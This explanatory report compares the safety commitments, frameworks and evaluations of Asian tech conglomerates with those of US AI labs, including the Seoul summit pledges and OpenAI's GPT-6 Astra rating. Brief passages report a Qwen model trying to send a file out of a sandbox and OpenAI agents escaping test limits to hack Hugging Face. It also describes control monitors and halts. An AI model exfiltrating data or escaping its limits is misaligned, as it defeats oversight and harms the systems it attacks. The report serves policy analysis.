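# Safety practices at Asian technology conglomerates that build large AI models

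## The companies, their models and the documents to be compared

The South Korean technology groups Samsung, Naver, LG and Kakao and their Chinese counterparts Alibaba and Baidu train their own large AI models, which are general-purpose programs that answer questions, write code and interpret images. None of them began as an AI company. They sell phones, search advertising, messaging, shopping and cloud computing, and they build models partly to improve those businesses. Their safety practices are what they do to keep the models from causing serious harm and what they tell the public about it. These practices are usually compared with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because much of the field's vocabulary developed around those four companies.

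### Six groups and their models

Samsung Electronics makes phones, memory chips and home appliances. It built its Gauss family of models mainly for its own devices and staff, and does not release the models' weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) reported that a new version, Gauss 4, appeared in test code in a November beta of Samsung's phone software before Samsung announced it.

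Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X model family. Its AI search service, AI Tab, has passed 10 million users, according to the ZDNet Korea report *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026). In June 2026, its subsidiary Naver Cloud unveiled HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a light model for drones and tactical vehicles. Naver shares the weights of smaller SEED models and keeps its largest models closed. A version with 500 billion parameters was in development in June, according to *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026).

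LG's businesses include electronics, chemicals, telecommunications and energy. Its central institute, LG AI Research, has trained the EXAONE models since 2021. The institute released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026, with 750 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). The newest version, K-EXAONE 2.5, followed on 9 November. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방* (황, 2026) describes free access through an API, which connects users to the model on LG's servers, but does not mention a download.

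Kakao owns KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use, and its family of AI models is called Kanana. The latest open release, Kanana-2-v-decide, reads text and images and makes narrow decisions for AI agents, such as sorting customer inquiries or choosing a tool. 서울신문's *카카오, AI 판단 돕는 의사결정 모델 오픈소스 공개* (2026) covered its release on 6 November. Kakao is also developing a larger Kanana model with 155 billion parameters, more than five times the size of a model it had already released openly, and had nearly finished training it in September, according to 이데일리's *카카오, 1550억개 '카나나' 승부수* (2026).

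Alibaba, the shopping and cloud group, and Baidu, the search company, have recently moved in opposite directions on openness. Alibaba's Qwen models gained much of their following because developers could download them. Its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November with 2.4 trillion parameters and, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models, including Qwen3.8-Flash, which Bloomberg covered in August (*Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model*, 2026).

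Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). The company has since open-sourced ERNIE 4.5 and, this November, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. It released the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

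### How close they are to the frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model can lose that status when rivals release better ones. The strictest voluntary commitments concern frontier models, and a company whose models trail can argue that those commitments do not apply to it. A weakness of this argument is that the help a model can give to someone planning an attack depends on the model's own capabilities, which do not fall when a rival releases a better one.

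Digital Today reported in January 2026 that K-EXAONE had scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines a model's results on a set of tests into one number. That put it seventh among open-weight models, in a top ten that also included six Chinese and three American models. That rank is no longer current. On 13 August, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31, the lowest of the four Korean models then competing in a government programme to build a national model. Motif 3, from a startup, led with 47 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*).

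The drop from 32 to 31 means little by itself, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index. It revised the index again in early September, and its co-founder George Cameron discussed the change with 장 (2026) in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. LG's sixteen-point gap to Motif is harder to dismiss, because both scores come from the same version on the same day. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government still kept LG in the programme and dropped Motif five days later. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, while experts and users awarded 60.

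LG says scale had to come first. Its co-head Lim Woohyung told 박 (2026), in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출*, that small models alone would hardly close the gap with the global technology companies, and that the modest gain was a necessary stage. K-EXAONE 2.5 may bear this out. LG's own measurements show an improvement of more than 70 percent in eight weeks on a composite of 24 tests, and a score of 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. LG says it aims to finish a frontier-level EXAONE by January 2027, which implies that it does not have one yet.

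Alibaba is closer to the frontier. In August its Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-placed Chinese model for text on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, though it trailed several Anthropic models. It came second for images, according to ChinaTechNews in *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Alibaba reported the launch scores for Qwen4-Max itself, and they are mixed. Stan cites 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, and 48.5 on another, where Opus 5.5 reached 59.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 reached 67.2. Qwen4-Max appears to be near the frontier, ahead on some tasks and well behind on others.

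The most telling evidence of Baidu's standing comes from its own management, which promised in August that ERNIE would return to the industry's top tier, implying that it had fallen out (TechNode, *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier*, 2026). Artificial Analysis scored four models for the Korean government in August, but none was from Naver, Kakao or Samsung, so that comparison does not show where they rank. Naver has named the Chinese models that lead in usage as rivals for its next model. Samsung's Gauss is the hardest to rank, because outsiders cannot download it and usually cannot tell when they are using it.

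### Why a conglomerate is harder to judge than a lab

A dedicated AI lab's model is its product, and the same people are responsible for both the model and the company. In a conglomerate, that responsibility is divided among several units. Naver's head office runs an AI Lab for long-range research, while Naver Cloud develops models for particular industries and sells them. LG AI Research builds EXAONE for a whole group of companies, and *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* (Nam, 2026) describes versions for manufacturing, science and finance. To coordinate across the group, ethics officers from LG's main affiliates meet every quarter, according to LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026). When one part of such a group makes a promise, readers still have to check which other parts it binds.

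The models also reach people who did not seek out an AI product. Kakao has developed a version of Kanana that runs on the phone, and 변 (2026), in *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보*, expected it to appear in KakaoTalk's main AI services. In a messaging app with tens of millions of users, even a model far less capable than the most advanced ones can do a good deal of ordinary harm through bad advice or leaked conversations. Frontier safety rules mostly don't cover these harms, but conglomerates have long experience of them and their documents tend to discuss them at length.

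A customer of one of these companies may be using another company's model. Samsung's phones pair Google's Gemini with the search service Perplexity, as 남궁 (2026), in *삼성vs애플 '손안의 AI'*, reported in January. Since 12 June Samsung's device division has also let its staff use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at work, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입*. Kakao wants its large Kanana model partly to depend less on outside AI. For a government-backed cybersecurity project, Naver Cloud is building on both its own HyperCLOVA X and its rival LG's EXAONE, with one line of models for attack and another for defence, as 김 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정*, reported.

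The safety of a company's service can differ from the safety of its own model. When a Galaxy owner asks Gemini a question, Google's safeguards apply, plus any that Samsung has added, so even a flawless document about Samsung's own model, Gauss, would not cover that exchange. The US companies differ from the Asian conglomerates in degree, since Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams also sit inside groups that depend on advertising and put models into products with very large audiences. Anthropic and OpenAI offer a clearer contrast on this point.

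### The terms

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base is an unusual example because it has had only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, according to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). Developers normally use later stages to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that work is left to whoever downloads this one. A company also cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them.

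One of two recurring dangers is *misuse risk*, the risk that people use a model to do serious harm, such as making a nerve agent. To reduce this risk in Qwen4-Max, Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve the model's cyberattack skills, kept data for defensive work, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

*Loss-of-control risk* is the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. In October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside. This is a small example of a control problem if the model acted unprompted, but if someone planted the behaviour, it is a problem of security and misuse that needs a different remedy.

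A *safety framework* is a company's published rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Its main tool is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the ability to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. The company then needs a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can give that help. It must also decide beforehand what it will do if the model can, because otherwise the threshold doesn't commit it to any action.

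Other terms describe daily practice. In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that developers can fix the faults. For example, a tester might ask for a poison recipe disguised as a scene in a novel. A *guard model* is a second, usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It might catch the request for a poison recipe before the main model receives it. A *risk taxonomy* is the organized list of harms against which a company checks its models. LG's has 226 categories. An *impact assessment* reviews whom a particular project could harm and how badly. LG carried out about 60 in 2025 and counted 219 potential risks. A *model card* is a document published with a model that reports its design, tests and limits; developers call the longer ones *system cards*. A useful card for a medical chatbot would give its error rate on drug doses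 and warn against using it for children if nobody had tested that use.

### What a document can prove

These documents show what a company discloses, which may be more or less than what it does. A firm may run tests and keep the results private because they would help attackers or hurt sales, or it may publish a procedure that its engineers skip when a launch is late. A missing disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a practice is absent, and a careful reader records "not disclosed" rather than "not done".

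Accounts of the same test result can also differ. LG scored K-EXAONE on KGC-SAFETY, its own test of safety in a Korean setting. In January Digital Today gave the result as 97.83. LG AI Research's *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026), a press release of 12 January, gave 96.2, and the accountability report in February gave 96.1. Apart from rounding, the first two accounts gave the same scores for two rival models, about 92.5 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and about 66.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, so a new scoring formula is an unlikely explanation. More probably, LG re-ran the test on its own model or corrected the result.

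The differences are small and K-EXAONE leads on every version, but LG both wrote and graded the test. The test has 2,260 items, so if 96.1 is a plain pass rate, K-EXAONE failed about 88 of them. The headline score doesn't show whether those failures were minor, such as rude jokes, or serious, such as instructions for explosives.

Each company can be judged by taking the evidence in order and comparing it with the US labs at each step. The first step is to look at what the company promised. Of the six, only Samsung and Naver accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Next comes the company's published framework, read against that promise, and then the law, because a company deserves no credit for doing what Korea or China already requires. Model cards and red-team reports show whether the rules led to any tests on an actual model, and outside researchers'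 findings show whether the results hold up. The last step is to find out who inside the group can hold back a model when the phone or search division is waiting for it, which is the hardest thing to learn from public sources.

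## What was promised at the Seoul summit and who kept it

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung Electronics and Naver were the only South Korean companies among them. The US developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed, so readers can judge them and the two Korean companies by the same commitments.

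### The eight undertakings

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Eight numbered undertakings set out how the company should behave and what its framework should cover.

The first commitment is to assess risk across a model's life. Signatories promised to do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with the results of outside evaluations where appropriate. A company that tests only finished models can therefore claim to comply, even though its staff may have used a dangerous model for months before the tests.

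The second undertaking requires signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. A company may define a threshold by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk or by other factors, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. A promise to avoid "unacceptable harm" would be too vague, but a threshold such as "the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help" could work because a tester can try it.

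The third commitment is to explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour and securing unreleased weights. Securing weights can't protect Naver's smaller open-weight models, because their weights are already public, so their other safeguards would have to keep working after a stranger had retrained the model.

The fourth promise is the strongest. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the limit. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. But the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, so it also decides how strict the promise is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life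 Institute grades AI companies.

The fifth undertaking commits signatories to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four and to check whether their safeguards are still adequate. Under the sixth, they assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five. Under the seventh, they report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The eighth requires them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

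Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including internal and external red teaming for severe threats, rewards or other incentives for outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. Companies usually do this reporting in model cards.

### Which models count, and the deadline

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which a footnote defines as highly capable general-purpose AI that handles many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many tests. Naver and Samsung could make the same argument more easily, since neither has shown that its models match the best.

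The argument is a better reason for skipping a test than for not publishing a framework. A company can fairly say that a small phone model needs no bioweapons evaluation. But the companies promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, and a company with no frontier model can still write down what it would do if it built one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

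The deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris, which began on Monday 10 February 2025. On the Friday before, the British government added four companies to the list: the chipmaker Nvidia, the US startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 and left the new companies three days to publish.

### A checklist from the text

The commitments can be turned into twelve yes-or-no questions. The numerals refer to the undertakings.

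1. Has the company published a safety framework focused on severe risks?
2. Did it publish the framework by 10 February 2025?
3. Does it assess severe risks before it deploys a model? (I)
4. Does it also assess them before or during training? (I)
5. Has it set thresholds for intolerable risk that are clear enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed them? (II)
6. Does it explain how it chose the thresholds, with specific examples? (II)
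7. Does it describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights? (III)
8. Does it promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them? (IV)
9. Does it check whether its safeguards still work, and add more when they do not? (V)
10. Does it assign responsibility for all this to particular people or bodies, with enough resources? (VI)
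11. Does it report publicly on how it has carried out these promises? (VII)
12. Does it explain whether and how outsiders take part in assessing risk? (VIII)

A reader can answer the questions about thresholds and halting from the framework alone. Answering the questions about testing requires evidence from an actual model, and the answer is "not disclosed" if the company has published none. A "no" on training is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a "no" on deployment, because the training commitment applies only "as appropriate".

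### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, a day after the commitments, 14 companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called it a voluntary commitment to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. Cisco joined the pledge that August.

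The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), preserved in "The World and Japan" Database, covers many more topics but commits companies to much less. Signatories promised internal policies for finding risks, using evaluation results and responding to safety incidents. They also promised to work with startups, train young people and develop services for vulnerable groups. Because the pledge sets no thresholds or deadline and doesn't commit companies to withholding a model or publishing a framework, a company could keep it in full and still get a "no" on most of the checklist.

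| Company | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Signed | Signed |
| Naver | Signed | Signed |
| LG (through LG AI Research) | Not signed | Signed |
| Kakao | Not signed | Signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed |
| Baidu | Not signed | Not signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
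| Meta | Signed | Not signed |

The signatories of the pledge, including LG and Kakao, "recognize" the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to work in line with them. This looks more like a courtesy than an acceptance of the commitments' eight specific duties, because the same passage also mentions an international code of conduct and a United Nations resolution. Companies could still join the commitments themselves in February 2025, and four did, but LG and Kakao did not.

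Alibaba and Baidu never made the Seoul commitments. Most Chinese companies were absent in May 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and the startup Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only one to sign then. Alibaba has invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, but their signatures do not commit Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute still listed Alibaba's cloud division as a non-signatory in July 2026. If Alibaba or Baidu lacks a framework, that is a gap in its safety practice, but the same gap at Samsung or Naver would also break a commitment made at Seoul.

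### How many of the 20 published a framework

In December 2025 METR listed twelve signatories that had published frameworks and six that had not. It described IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other gadget.

More recent evidence covers only some of the 20. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Z.ai or the French developer Mistral. For MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the count still relies on METR's list.

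| Position | Signatories | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | June 2026 |
| Framework published | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | December 2025 |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung Electronics | December 2025 |
| No framework | Mistral AI, Z.ai | June 2026 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | December 2025 |

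The best available count for late 2026 is therefore still twelve companies with a framework, six without and two in between. The count would change if any of the four companies in the last row has published one since METR's list came out.

The six signatories that have not kept the central promise include all three Chinese ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not limited to Chinese companies, and the other three come from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the American signatories, however, have kept the promise.

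Z.ai also shows that a company can take precautions without publishing a framework. In August 2026 it held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and it published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some companies with polished frameworks may have done less to assess a model before release. But without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what result would have made Z.ai withhold the weights permanently, or whether it will delay the release of its next model for a similar evaluation.

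### Why nobody enforces the commitments

The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. Home governments may advise on thresholds, evaluate models and receive information too sensitive to publish, but the text gives them no power to declare a breach. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), but companies still set their own, so there is no common limit to enforce.

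The British government has done little with its role as co-host. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament how the government was helping to ensure that signatories honoured their promises. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in writing that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with the major developers. Asked the same day about Google's compliance over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, Clark (2025), in *Google*, did not say whether the company had complied, but welcomed a framework it had recently published.

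Google had released that model in March 2025 without a model card, then published a six-page one three weeks later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping the commitments.

The campaign group PauseAI, which published the letter, had checked Google's conduct against each of the Seoul undertakings. It concluded that Google had violated the spirit of the first, which is to assess risk before deployment, because the safety report came almost a month after the public could use the model and did not mention outside testing. That charge is weak, because Google could have assessed the risks before deployment and published the report later.

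PauseAI's other charge is stronger. Google would not say whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked, though it had promised to explain this in the eighth undertaking. In August, after the letter and five months after the release, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Public pressure may have helped to get this answer.

Samsung and Naver face less of this pressure. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but none from South Korea. A Korean signatory that falls short of its commitments is less likely to be named in a ranking or a parliamentary question.

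Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises gives little reason to expect that they will keep the Seoul ones without supervision. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By the following April, three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The poor result on weights is worrying because securing them is one of the Seoul text's main safeguards against severe misuse.

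Some British lawmakers now doubt that promises are enough. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

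### What later summits did about follow-up

The Paris summit in February 2025 was the obvious time to check who had met the deadline. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the summit focused instead on the promise and opportunity of AI, which disappointed some civil society groups, and left it unclear what would happen to the commitments.

The India summit in February 2026 moved further from Seoul's focus on safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety as the organizing idea towards the spread and adoption of AI. Companies there endorsed new voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover data on how people use AI and evaluations in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Such evaluations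 could help Korean or Indian users whose languages the usual tests neglect, but they do not show whether a company has kept its Seoul promise on severe risks.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint White House commitment on severe risks that covers independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six had already accepted the Seoul commitments, Nvidia in February 2025 and the others at the summit.

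The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), made in Paris on 9 November, names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. In it, developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate and have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration goes further than Seoul by explicitly covering internal use, but it still sets no shared risk limits. A French safety group said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

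The lists of signatories from the Dutch government and Stanciuc differ slightly, but neither includes any of the six Asian conglomerates or the South Korean government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. Both include Mistral, which in June still had not published the framework it promised in 2024.

### Whether a late or partial document counts

There is a good case for crediting companies that publish late. A framework is meant to guide decisions about future models, and one published six months after the deadline can still guide every later release. If late frameworks got no credit, companies that missed the deadline would have little reason to publish one. The four companies that joined on the eve of the summit also had almost no time to write one.

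The argument against excusing late publication is that the deadline was the easiest term for outsiders to check. They only had to confirm that a document existed on 10 February 2025, while people can disagree about whether a threshold is precise enough. A company that published late also released any models in the meantime without telling the public what risk it would refuse to accept. The checklist therefore has separate items for publication and punctuality, so a late company gets credit for the document but is still marked as missing the deadline.

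Partial documents are harder to classify, and published tallies treat them differently. METR (2025) described IBM's and Samsung's papers in March as "similar documents" to the frameworks it was comparing, but by December it had put them in a separate category. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight of the 20 signatories as having failed, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung are both counted as failures. Either twelve or fourteen companies kept the promise to publish, depending on whether these two count.

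Samsung signed a promise about severe risks, and a document about other risks does not fulfil it. Samsung's best defence is that a framework should fit the product. A model small enough to run on a phone probably cannot give an expert much help with a weapon, and rules about privacy or harmful answers may protect Samsung's users better than a threshold the model will never reach. But if any paper on responsible AI counted, the Seoul commitments would require no more of a company than the Business Pledge does.

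Even full frameworks can fall short. Nine days after the deadline summit in Paris began, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks published by December. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54 percent. According to the study, many commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

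Naver's inclusion among the twelve therefore means a "yes" on the first question but shows little else. For Samsung, the answer depends on whether its on-device framework covers severe risks at all.

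## How the US labs' safety frameworks work

Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve then existing frameworks and identified nine recurring elements. Only six frameworks had all nine, and Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's were among them.

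### From a threat to a decision

A safety framework starts with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. A useful threat model also identifies what stops people from causing the harm today. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle for a novice who wants to make a known pathogen is laboratory skill, much of which people learn by doing experiments and rarely write down.

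The company then sets a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021.

Companies can't ask novices to make a pathogen with a model's help, so their evaluations use safer tasks that need similar skills. OpenAI runs four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and sets a score for each, based on how well experts do. A model that passes that score may have crossed the threshold, and staff then weigh the result with other evidence, such as red teaming.

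The company also has to make sure that the test shows everything the model can do. Otherwise, a model can pass only because the test understated its abilities. GPT-6 Astra refused many of the 60 questions in a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and scored 63 percent, below the expert baseline of 80. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90. The higher figure is safer to use because a user who gets around the refusals can obtain whatever knowledge the model has. METR calls this element full capability elicitation and found it in only seven of the twelve frameworks, fewer than any other element.

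Crossing a threshold triggers two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures stop users from getting dangerous help. The company must then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. If it is not, the framework may require a halt. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. A company that only halts deployment can keep training the model and using it internally, where the model itself could still start a cyberattack.

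### The current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it still used version 2, from April 2025, to rate GPT-6 Astra. The Google DeepMind and Meta rows below describe the framework versions METR covered in December 2025, and either company may have revised its own since.

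| Framework | Risk domains | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Include chemical and biological weapons, and AI research | Capability thresholds | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its deployed models and remains free to pause |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High, Critical | High requires safeguards before deployment; Critical also requires them during development |
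| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Critical Capability Levels | Stronger safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high, critical | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |

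All four companies judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added those powers in April (Anthropic, 2026).

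The frameworks share vocabulary but differ in the risks they cover. Google DeepMind's has levels for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, while Meta's covers only what people might do with a model. A Meta model could therefore resist human control without crossing any of Meta's thresholds, unless it also gave serious help with an attack.

### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to release

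OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated Critical, so it shows what the upper threshold requires in practice.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The company began to strengthen its safeguards before it had a firm answer.

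OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, and gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

This evidence was strong but not conclusive. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two in these expert tests. The security firm Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a rating of High, but it chose Critical and lost time and money as a result.

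A Critical rating requires safeguards even while a model is in development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. The company seems to have worked out many of the details in August, when Astra was already in training. It encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted network access and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules.

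It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

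For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, added systems that block harmful answers, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to approved users. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on these measures, and OpenAI's leadership judged the measures sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, partly because the full version could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see the threshold, many of the test results and the decision, but not all of the steps between them.

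In biology, Astra stayed at High. It passed the indicative score on three of the four tests for that level, and OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. It passed none of the four tests for Critical, the level for models that can help experts design new threats or carry out the whole process themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that it had struggled to set passing scores for three of those tests, and it relied on sources including internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The "below Critical" rating therefore depends on provisional scores that OpenAI expects to revise.

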